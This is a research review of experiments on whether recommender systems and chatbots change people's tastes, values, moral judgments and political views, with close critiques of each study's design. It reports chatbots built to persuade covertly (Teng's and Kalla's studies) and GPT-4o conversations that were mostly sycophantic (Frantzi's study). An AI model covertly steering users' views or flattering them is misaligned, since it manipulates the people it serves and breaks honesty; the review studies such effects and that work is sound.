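On a real platform, researchers can at least change what people see and measure what they then watch. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues did this at Netflix, where most of them worked. They randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, and fewer from outside it.

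The experiment was a check on a model that separates a viewer's taste from the effect of displaying a title. In the model, the appeal of title j to viewer i on day t is

appeal = taste of i for j on day t + display bonus for j + random variation.

In the model, the viewer watches the most appealing title that day, or nothing. A title's appeal includes a taste term, which a neural network computes from everything the viewer has watched so far, and a bonus that depends on whether the title appears in the large banner, among the top 25 recommendations or among the top 100. Because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to enjoy them anyway, a simple comparison would confuse the effects of taste with the effects of display. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compare viewers and titles that look the same to the recommender, and assume that any remaining difference in what it displays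 is effectively random. Some of that difference is deliberate, because Netflix randomizes some recommendations to learn about its viewers.

To test the model, the researchers calculated where viewing went when titles became less prominent. If demoted titles lose 100 views and a particular drama gains 20, the diversion ratio to that drama is 0.2. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment. This is good evidence that the model captures how viewing responds to the display, at least over five weeks.

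The model also estimates the effect of random recommendations, the baseline that Carroll and colleagues proposed. If Netflix recommended titles at random, engagement, meaning the chance that a viewer watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16%. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true fall would be larger, because people would stop trusting the recommendations. Random recommendations would therefore change how much people watch as well as what they watch, whereas the simulated users could not change how much they watched.

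They also divide up the difference in how likely two viewers are to watch a title, where one gets a recommendation for it and the other is an average viewer who does not. The first viewer is more likely to watch, and 51.3% of the difference arises because Netflix picked someone who was already more likely to do so. Another 6.8% is the boost that a recommendation gives an average viewer, and 41.9% is the additional boost it gives the people Netflix picks.

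The model produces that last share without any change in taste, though it may sound like a sign that well-aimed recommendations change tastes. The display bonus for a title is the same for everyone and multiplies the odds of watching it. If it triples the odds, a viewer's chance of watching rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%, or from 2% to about 5.8%. The second increase is far larger because the viewer was more likely to watch to begin with.

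The model's main limitation for studying preference change is that it can count the effects of past recommendations as taste. Suppose Netflix displays a thriller to someone who rarely watches them, and they watch it. The next day, the thriller is part of the viewing history fed to the network, which may raise its estimate of their taste for the genre. The model attributes any later thriller viewing to taste, even if the first viewing was due to the display. It can therefore estimate what today's viewers would watch if the display changed, but not what they would have come to like under years of different recommendations. The display bonus also combines the effect of making people aware of a title with the effect of suggesting that it may suit them, and both can change what someone chooses without changing what they want.

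A more direct test is to remove the recommendations and see whether behaviour returns to what it was before. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment in which Spotify gave some users personalised podcast recommendations. After these stopped, the researchers found no lasting difference in listening, either in what people sought out themselves or in what they played through recommendations. The exposure was short, so the result doesn't rule out slower changes, but it suggests that displaying recommendations can alone account for a difference in listening while they are shown.

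### A campaign that changed the feed

When behaviour does not return to what it was, the users, the recommender or both may have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the videos' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

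The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Time spent on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the campaign group that week, and total time was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. The published standard errors are too small because they treat each day of a person's use as independent. But even if eight days from one person carried no more information than one, the effect on total time during the campaign would be more than four standard errors from zero.

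Luo and colleagues argue that the effect lasted because the algorithm had learned from the campaign. Before the campaign, the platform rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The campaign provided that evidence, and the algorithm kept using it. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the feed became better at serving them.

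To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people played.

A change in the algorithm should alter the mix of recommended videos, while a new taste for celebrity content should also lead people to play a larger share of the related videos they are shown. For each of 38 categories, Luo and colleagues measured how closely it was associated with celebrity entertainment before the campaign. The more closely associated categories gained more space in the feed (p < 0.001). The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in the closely associated ones (p = 0.23). If the two patterns are treated as independent, the published slopes and p-values imply that they differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is probably real.

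A change in the feed does not show that the users stayed the same, because the feed also responds to users. If the campaign had given people a new interest, they would have watched more of the related videos and the algorithm would have recommended more of them. Luo and colleagues attribute the general rise in the share of videos played to better choices of video within each category, but admit that users may have become more attached to the platform. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not touch, stayed the same, which is some evidence against greater attachment.

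Sleep habits could also explain part of the result. The platform ranks videos partly by time of day. If its night-time feeds contain more games and anime, people who stay up later will receive more of both, even if the algorithm has learned nothing new about them. Over the following eight weeks, games gained 3.9% in feed share relative to the control group and anime gained 2.5%, while celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%. This pattern would be odd if the algorithm had mainly learned that these users liked celebrities.

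Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity videos grew most among users who had previously received a moderate number, as their theory predicts. But the differences between these users and the heaviest recipients were only about one and a half standard errors, and those standard errors are probably too small.

The experiment shows that the campaign caused a lasting change in behaviour, but not how much of that change came from the retrained algorithm, people's habits or their preferences. Giving both groups an identical feed afterwards would rule out the algorithm as a cause of any remaining difference between them.

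Because recommenders learn from all their users together, what the campaign group watched may also have altered the control group's feeds during the experiment. Luo and colleagues expect this to make the measured effect too small, though the bias may be slight because only 10% of users were in the campaign. Pappalardo and colleagues regard such interference as a general limitation of experiments on platforms, since the control group is never fully isolated from the treatment group's choices.

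### Six weeks with an unfamiliar genre

Music studies come closer to measuring taste. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked more than 300 Spotify users to choose a genre to explore from a list that put the genres furthest from their current tastes first. A random half received a playlist of songs from that genre close to what they already liked, and the other half received songs more typical of the genre. In three later sessions over six weeks, both groups could use a slider to adjust the balance between familiar and typical songs and save a new playlist.

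The starting playlist influenced where users set the slider in the second session, but this effect faded in later sessions. After six weeks, users' most-played Spotify tracks had moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen. Liang and Willemsen call this "some objective evidence for preference change".

But everyone used the tool, so there was no control group to show how far people's listening would have moved without it. People who chose to explore jazz may already have been getting interested in it, and their choice of genre would reveal this, just as choosing a poster reveals a liking that an earlier rating missed. The playlists were also saved to users' own Spotify accounts, so playing them just to try them out for the study could put their songs among a user's top tracks. A better comparison would be with people who chose a genre in the same way but had to wait six weeks for the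 playlist.

Researchers can ask people about their attitudes instead of relying on what they happened to play. Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most participants did not know or like the genre much beforehand. They became more open to listening to it, and both their positive and their negative associations with it weakened. A recommender that only adapted to its users would not by itself change their answers this way. But the answers could also have changed because participants spent 12 weeks paying attention to the genre and answering questions about it.

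## Values and moral judgments after talking with a chatbot

In three experiments from 2026, people's values or moral judgments shifted after one session with a chatbot, and in a fourth, their opinions about feminism shifted. One might expect values to be harder to change than a taste in music, because people apply them to many decisions. The experiments produced different results on how long such shifts last. They also differ in what the control group did and in whether people answered the same questions each time. Both differences affect how much of the shift we can attribute to the AI.

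### Chatbots that gave no advice

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. In each, personal ambitions conflicted with obligations to other people. One member of a couple could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where the couple preferred to live. A second person had a sports scholarship and wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. A third had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

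The session typically took about half an hour and had three phases. In each phase, participants read one dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. AI appeared only in the second phase. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to talk with each of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and another 50 to a control group. They instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any values. People could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes. On the same screen, the control group read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

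The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges values in four groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation, which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which covers care for others, concern relations with other people. Participants read short portraits of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. Rahman and colleagues combined the average ratings into a single score:

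personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

The weights match the number of questions on each group of values, and a positive score means that personal values count for more. Scores in all four conditions started below zero. After the conversations, the score had risen by 0.43 points (0.51 SD) more among ChatGPT users than in the control group, by 0.38 points (0.46 SD) more among Claude users and by 0.31 points (0.37 SD) more among Gemini users. All three differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. After the next task, a new dilemma without any AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08.

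### Three questionnaires instead of one

Rahman and colleagues used parallel forms, which are different sets of questions meant to measure the same thing, to keep people from repeating their earlier answers. The full questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 narrower values. The researchers split it into three sets with one portrait per value, and each person answered a different set in each phase.

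To check that the sets were interchangeable, the researchers had 100 other people answer all three in one sitting, with no AI involved. Agreement between the sets (1 is perfect) was 0.83 and 0.84 for the two social groups of values, but only 0.66 and 0.73 for the two personal ones. The instrument was therefore least reliable for the values that later changed most. Average scores also differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the chatbots' effect. The sets passed a formal equivalence test, but the test allowed differences of up to 0.5 points, which is larger than that effect.

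The result doesn't depend on that test, because the researchers varied the order of the sets and gave every condition the same mix of sets in every phase. If one set produces higher scores than another, it raises scores equally in all four conditions and doesn't affect the comparison between them.

### A control group that also moved

Rahman and colleagues report each group's own change as a length and an angle on a circle of values. Converting both back to the personal-focus scale gives roughly the following changes since the first phase.

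| Group | After the chat or text | One task later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.55 | +0.3 |
| Claude | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| Control | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The control group's scores kept rising, and by the third phase they had shifted almost as much as the chatbot groups' scores. That rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing in the gap between the control and chatbot groups from the second phase to the third, and the fall in the chatbot groups' scores accounted for the rest. Without the control group, these data would suggest that chatbots moved people's values by about half a point and that around half of the shift lasted.

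The cause of the control group's rise is unclear. Three dilemmas in a row about ambition and duty may gradually have brought ambition to mind, in which case subtracting the rise is right. The rise could also include a slow effect of the AI-written text, in which case subtracting the rise would hide some AI influence. A fifth group that saw nothing written by an AI would have helped distinguish these explanations.

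With 50 people in each group, the estimates are also imprecise. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.13 points, so the true effect of ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.69. The margin is the same in the third phase, so a remaining effect of 0.2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The agreement between the three chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three comparisons use the same 50 control participants. If those participants' scores happened to rise unusually little in the second phase, all three effects would look too large.

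A bigger problem is that people in the chatbot groups spent longer on the second phase, 12.4 to 13.7 minutes compared with 9.1 in the control group, a median gap of 3.7 minutes. They also typed out their own thoughts and may have met considerations that the fixed text did not contain. A friend who asked good questions for four minutes might have had the same effect. The amount of text people received from the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. This is weak evidence against an effect of sheer exposure, but it doesn't show whether thinking for longer made a difference.

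A rise in overall ratings also accounts for part of the pattern. Following Schwartz, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score on each group of values, so that someone who gives high ratings to everything doesn't appear to value everything more than others do. Suppose a woman rates her ambition 3 and her care for others 5, and later rates them 4 and 5. Her average rises from 4 to 4.5, so her adjusted care score falls from +1 to +0.5, even though she cares as much as before. Similarly, adjusted self-transcendence fell in the chatbot groups, but the unadjusted ratings hardly changed.

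The adjustment did not cause the shift in personal focus, because that score is the difference between two averages and the subtraction cancels out. In the example, the score goes from −2 to −1 with or without the adjustment. But if ratings of care for others were already close to the maximum of 6, a general tendency to agree more could have raised only the other ratings. The safest description is that people said ambition and achievement were more like them than before, without becoming less concerned for others.

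Rahman and colleagues did not score whether people's advice favoured ambition or duty, so the experiment can't show whether the shift affected any decision. The advice did share more words and meaning with the person's own chat than with someone else's chat about the same dilemma, but people who borrowed more from their chat did not show a larger shift.

By the third phase, profiles in the chatbot groups had become more alike in how pronounced they were. Their spread had fallen by 8% to 22%, while the spread in the control group had grown by 12%. There was no significant difference in the second phase. This result needs replication, because part of the gap comes from the control group and it is hard to see why an effect of the AI would appear only after people had stopped using it.

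On the evidence so far, the conversations probably caused the average shift, but the shift behaved like a context effect. It appeared while people had a conversation about someone's ambitions fresh in mind and was undetectable after the next dilemma. A short-lived shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

It is easier to tell whether the AI matters, or only the extra thinking, when chatbots take opposite sides. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud for about ten minutes with different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had no assigned position, one supported the view that feminism has not gone far enough, and one supported the view that it has gone too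 far. The researchers told the last two versions to keep to their position if they could defend it, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short audio message about their own views. Everyone then rated feminism again.

In the control group, the two answers correlated at 0.94, which is very stable compared with most measures in this report, though people answered only minutes apart and could remember their first answer. With the sample's SD of 2.68 points, this correlation implies that individual changes had an SD of about 0.9 points. Even here, a person would have to move by almost two points before ordinary variation became an unlikely explanation.

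| Model's position | Effect compared with the control group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 0.16 |
| None assigned | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| Too far | +0.38 | 0.12 |

The model without a position therefore moved opinions by about 0.14 SD toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. Frantzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model leans that way by default. Two other results fit their explanation. The version that argued for this view had a larger effect, and it offered evidence in 98% of conversations. The version that argued that feminism has gone too far did so in 88%, and more often hedged or changed the subject.

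But judging by the published averages, the control group also moved about 0.2 points toward "not far enough", after only a short recording. If a minute or two of reflection moves people in that direction, ten minutes might move them further, whoever they talk to. The figure of −0.37 therefore combines the model's lean with the effect of a longer discussion. Testing a model that asks neutral questions from a script would help separate the two effects.

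The gap between the two models with opposite positions is much stronger evidence. Both groups had conversations of similar length on the same topic, and their opinions ended up 1.34 points apart, or half an SD. Extra thinking alone can't explain that gap. Demand effects might explain some of it, because in the second question people were asked to reconsider in light of their conversation. The control group saw the same wording about its reflection exercise, but that exercise didn't hint at a desired answer.

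Flattery might also explain the opinion change. A second AI model, which the researchers checked against human coders, classed 87% to 98% of the conversations as sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot either avoided any real challenge to the user or softened it with excessive praise. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but so few conversations lacked it that the comparison has little statistical power. Sycophancy was associated with a more positive experience of the conversation.

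About 29% of those who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis. Most of them never started a conversation, often because of technical trouble, so the content of the chats probably wasn't why they left. But the difference in dropout between conditions was close to statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the experiment can't show whether a shift of this kind would last even a few hours.

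### Twenty dilemmas, answered three times

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did follow people up in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and another that reasoned from outcomes, favouring whatever does the most good overall. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without AI.

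The scoring method, called process dissociation, separates two tendencies that a single answer mixes together. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify it, and both kinds of reasoning reject it. The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U, and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability D. That gives

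U = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

D = share of beneficial harms rejected / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and four of the ten beneficial ones has U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. D can't be calculated for someone who always decides by outcomes, because its denominator, 1 − U, is then zero, so the researchers had to exclude one participant. The table shows average scores, rescaled so that a difference of 1 is about one SD.

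| Score | Model | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (D) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules (D) | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcomes (U) | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcomes (U) | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 SD on the rules score and 0.98 SD on the outcomes score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, which Lyu and colleagues describe as slight decay. But with each group's starting score subtracted, the effect on the rules score fell by more than two fifths, from 0.88 to 0.50, while the effect on the outcomes score fell from 1.00 to 0.83. Lyu and colleagues conclude that only the rule-based model's influence faded, because its decline was statistically significant and the other was not. But the two groups' scores fell by 0.23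 and 0.16, which is too small a difference to show that one kind of influence lasts longer.

The follow-up had no group without AI, so each model's group served as the control for the other. This comparison controls for drift, practice and the effect of discussing dilemmas at length, but it doesn't show how far either model moved people from where they would otherwise have been. A second experiment with 274 Americans included a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised the rules score by 0.77 SD and the outcome-based model raised the outcomes score by 0.67 SD. The rule-based model also lowered the outcomes score by 0.75 SD, so a gap between the two models' groups can combine a rise in one with a fall in the other.

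Of the 160 people who joined the three-wave experiment, 34 did not complete it and two more were excluded, leaving 124 in the analysis. Only people who dropped out after interacting with a model could bias the comparison, and the overall dropout rate of 21% does not show how many did so.

The second experiment also tested whether the influence spread to subjects the models had never discussed. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. People with higher rules scores tended to oppose them, and Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based model reduced support for ten of the policies "through" this score. This indirect effect is the model's influence on the score multiplied by the score's association with the policy rating. It can be statistically significant even if the model's users opposed the policies no more than the control group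 did. The experiment had no follow-up, so it can't show whether any such spread lasts.

### Five-minute chats and extreme first answers

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting effects from much less contact. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who had performed badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Forty-seven people rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

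| Conversation | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated subject | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Groups split by their first rating are prone to regression to the mean. The average first rating was about 6.1. If the retest correlation were 0.7, roughly what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral dilemmas, ratings that began at 7.48 would fall to about 7.05 and ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to about 4.05 without a chatbot. On that rough estimate, regression would account for more than half of the change at two weeks in both directions.

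The control ratings in the table can't show this, because they mix high and low ratings whose movements cancel out. The study's main index of persuasion has the same problem. It counts any move in the chatbot's intended direction as positive for the moral conversations, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative for the unrelated ones. If regression alone turned an 8 into a 7 and a 4 into a 5, the index would average (1/8 + 1/4)/2 = 0.19 for the moral conversations but (−1/8 + 1/4)/2 = 0.06 for the others. Teng and colleagues found 0.16 and 0.03 at two weeks, a similar difference.

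They were aware of the problem, and in their supplement they split the control acts into those with first ratings above and below 5. Immediately after the conversations, the persuaded ratings had moved significantly more than control ratings from the same side of the scale (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). This is better evidence of an immediate effect, but someone who has spent five minutes discussing dogs and cats can repeat her first rating from memory, while someone who has just discussed the act has to judge it afresh. A fresh judgment adds new response error, which causes regression to the mean. A balanced discussion of the same act would be a fairer control.

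The evidence for persistence is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the persuaded ratings held steady. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion in one condition and regression in the other, but it also means that the control ratings were moving toward the persuaded ones. Testing for persistence requires comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up between persuaded and control acts with similar starting points, and the supplement tests only the two halves of that period separately.

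The data do not support the claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks. Ratings after the conversations about leniency fell by a further 0.17 points, and so did the control ratings. The experiment also does not show that AI influence outlasts human influence, because no participant talked with a human persuader. Teng and colleagues base that suggestion on an earlier study, which found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days.

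They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have noticed that the chatbot was arguing for leniency and still liked it.

### What lasting change can show

A difference between randomly assigned groups that lasts two weeks is good evidence against a passing context effect, and random assignment also rules out ordinary drift. This argument is strongest for the study by Lyu and colleagues, whose groups differed only in the model they talked to. It is weaker for the study by Teng and colleagues, because regression to the mean also persists.

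Persistence doesn't reveal what persisted, and here the choice of questions matters.

| Experiment | Last measurement | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One task later | New but matched |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Straight after | Same |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two weeks later | Same |
| Teng and colleagues | Two weeks later | Same |

One possibility is that people remember their earlier answers. Suppose a share m of participants repeat the answers they gave after the conversation, and the rest answer as if the conversation had never happened. The effect at follow-up is then m times the original effect. Matching the results of the three-wave experiment would require m to be 57% for the rules score and 83% for the outcomes score. The first figure is conceivable, but the second is hard to believe for 20 dilemmas after two weeks, so exact memory is unlikely to be the whole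 explanation.

Participants don't have to remember each answer, though. Someone who recalls deciding that the numbers matter most can reconstruct the rest, and may want to appear consistent to the researchers or to herself. If she still finds the argument convincing, she has really changed her mind, but her answers would look the same if she were only standing by what she said and her preference may then be the same as before.

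Demand effects can last as well. A participant who worked out in the first session what the researchers hoped to find will probably still remember it when they send her the same questions two weeks later. The follow-up would be more convincing if it were part of an apparently unrelated survey.

A lasting change might also be in how a participant sees the facts of the case. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to argue for leniency by raising mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or missing information. After such a conversation, a participant may imagine that the manager had no better candidate. As long as she did, she would judge this promotion less harshly, while disapproving of favouritism as much as before.

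Testing people on new cases would help with several of these problems. Someone who has become more tolerant of favouritism should also be more lenient toward a head teacher who hires a nephew. She would have no earlier answer about that case to repeat, and no chatbot would have described the circumstances to her. Rahman and colleagues used new questions but stopped testing after half an hour, while the two experiments with a two-week delay reused the original questions.

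Even a lasting effect that extended to new questions would not be unique to AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others more. Researchers could still detect its effect four weeks later.

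## Political views after one assigned conversation and after eight weeks of ordinary use

In the experiments on values and moral judgments, researchers chose the subject that participants discussed with a chatbot. People who use a chatbot at home choose their own subjects and may never mention the one a would-be persuader cares about. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two situations in one experiment, with the analysis planned in advance. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third used the unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive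 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points, more than ten times as much. Both units describe the same effects. If attitudes were normally distributed and answers evenly split, a shift of 0.36 SD would move about 14% of people from one answer to the other, and more if many people started near the dividing line.

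Neither effect would be visible in one person. If the retest correlation were 0.8, ordinary changes in individuals' views would have a standard deviation 0.63 times the original standard deviation, nearly twice the effect of the open conversation.

### What the unmodified chatbot subtracts

Random assignment controls for ordinary drift over the eight weeks, and giving the control group the unmodified chatbot also controls for the effects of using a chatbot at all. If the underlying model leans toward one side by default, as GPT-4o may have done in the experiment on feminism, both groups are exposed to that lean. Both groups may also think harder about the policy because they asked a chatbot about it. If the control group had used no chatbot, these effects could not have been separated from the effect of the covert arguments.

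The control also removes regression to the mean. The chatbot argued against whatever view a person already held, so any drift back toward the average would look like persuasion. Suppose views are normally distributed and the chatbot pushes everyone toward the middle. People would start an average of 0.8 SD from the mean, and with a retest correlation of 0.8 they would drift back by a fifth of that distance, or 0.16 SD, which is almost five times the reported effect of the covert arguments. People who used the unmodified chatbot would drift just as far, so comparing the two groups cancels the drift.

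The figure of 0.034 SD is the effect of adding covert arguments to a chatbot that people were using anyway. Because the control group used the unmodified chatbot, the comparison leaves out any change in views that the chatbot itself caused over the eight weeks. Detecting that change would require a group without a chatbot.

An effect of 0.034 SD is also hard to distinguish from zero. With three groups of equal size and a retest correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.026 SD after adjusting for people's first answers. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.09 SD. Even the top of that range is only a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

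### How often the subject came up

The covert chatbot could persuade only people who brought up the policy. If it had no effect on anyone else, then

average effect on everyone = share of people who brought up the policy × average effect on those people.

An average of 0.034 SD could therefore come from weak arguments that reached nearly everyone or from strong arguments that reached very few.

| Share who brought up the policy | Effect on those people that would give 0.034 SD overall |
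|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

If one user in ten raised the policy, covert arguments were about as persuasive as the open conversation, and low exposure explains the whole gap. If half of the users raised it, low exposure explains only a small part of the gap, and something about scattered, unannounced arguments makes them weak. The average effect is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't establish that covert persuasion doesn't work. It does show that, either way, a chatbot that waits for its subject to come up has little influence on the average user.

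Researchers could use the chat logs to separate the two explanations without the usual risk of bias from grouping people by what they did after being assigned a chatbot. The covert chatbot behaves like the unmodified one until the policy first comes up, so its arguments can't have caused the first mention. Researchers could therefore fairly compare everyone in the covert group who raised the policy at least once with everyone in the control group who did. Comparing people who raised it five times would not be fair, because someone irritated by the chatbot's replies might have stopped asking. Even the fair comparison would apply only to people who discuss economic policy with chatbots, who may hold firmer views than others or may be asking because they are undecided.

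### Why nobody can subtract 23% from 21 points

People change about 23% of their repeated choices between imaginary candidates, but this doesn't mean that a shift of 21 points is smaller than noise. The 23% is a flip rate, which measures gross change by counting switches in both directions, while the 21 points are net change relative to a control group. The invented figures below show how little can be inferred about one from the other. Each group has 1,000 people, half of whom support a policy at first, and the chatbot argues for the policy.

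| Group | Switched to support | Switched to opposition | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 115 | 115 | 23% | 0 |
| Chatbot, first case | 325 | 115 | 44% | +21 points |
| Chatbot, second case | 220 | 10 | 23% | +21 points |

In the second case, the same number of people switched as in the control group, yet the chatbot raised support by 21 points. Subtracting 23 from 21 gives −2, which doesn't correspond to anything in the table. The comparison with the control group already accounts for random switches, because they are equally common in both groups.

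When the chatbot argues against each person's own view, every switch counts as a success for it, including random ones, so the control group's switch rate has to be subtracted. If 10% of the control group switched and 31% of the group with the open conversation did, the effect would be 21 percentage points. The control group's rate is the right one to subtract because it comes from the same question over the same eight weeks. A rate from candidate choices repeated within minutes would not be a suitable substitute, especially since answers to ordinary policy questions are often more stable.

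### One conversation about a candidate or a policy

The open conversation in Kalla's experiment resembles most earlier research on political persuasion by AI. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the American presidential experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, by the think tank AEI. The chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale of preference, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects in the Canadian and Polish elections were larger, at about 10 points.

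As in the experiment with rule-based and outcome-based models, each chatbot's group served as the control for the other, so the gap between the groups can include movement in both directions.

Rating two candidates against each other on a scale comes closer to measuring a preference than rating agreement with a single statement, because it requires a comparison. But a 3.9-point shift on that scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched candidates. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still prefers Trump by a wide margin and will presumably vote for him.

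*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group talked with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. Relative to that group, AI raised agreement by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win cash prizes.

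The difference between the AI and the control conversation includes every effect specific to the policy, such as that of thinking about it for 14 minutes. Comparing the AI with the human persuaders removes most of these effects, because both discussed the same policies and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The 4.6-point gap between the AI and elite debaters is therefore the better estimate of what the AI itself contributed. A very good human could have achieved the other two-thirds of the AI's effect.

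Even that gap seems to come mainly from speed and length. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching (0.0 points difference, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). These limits also reduced factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. As with the commuter's bicycle, people may have learned something about a policy's consequences without changing what they want from government.

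Hackenburg and colleagues also report that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI. Some of them would have switched anyway, since in the earlier example of 1,000 people, random error alone made 6% to 27% of recorded opponents look like converts. The human persuaders' conversion rates of 24% to 34% contain the same kind of noise. The published 16.5-point difference between AI and human persuaders is therefore much more informative than the 48%.

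Several teams asked people again later.

| Study | Control group | Delay | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* | Placebo | Five weeks | 57% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | No persuasive conversation | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | The opposing chatbot | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat about a neutral subject | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

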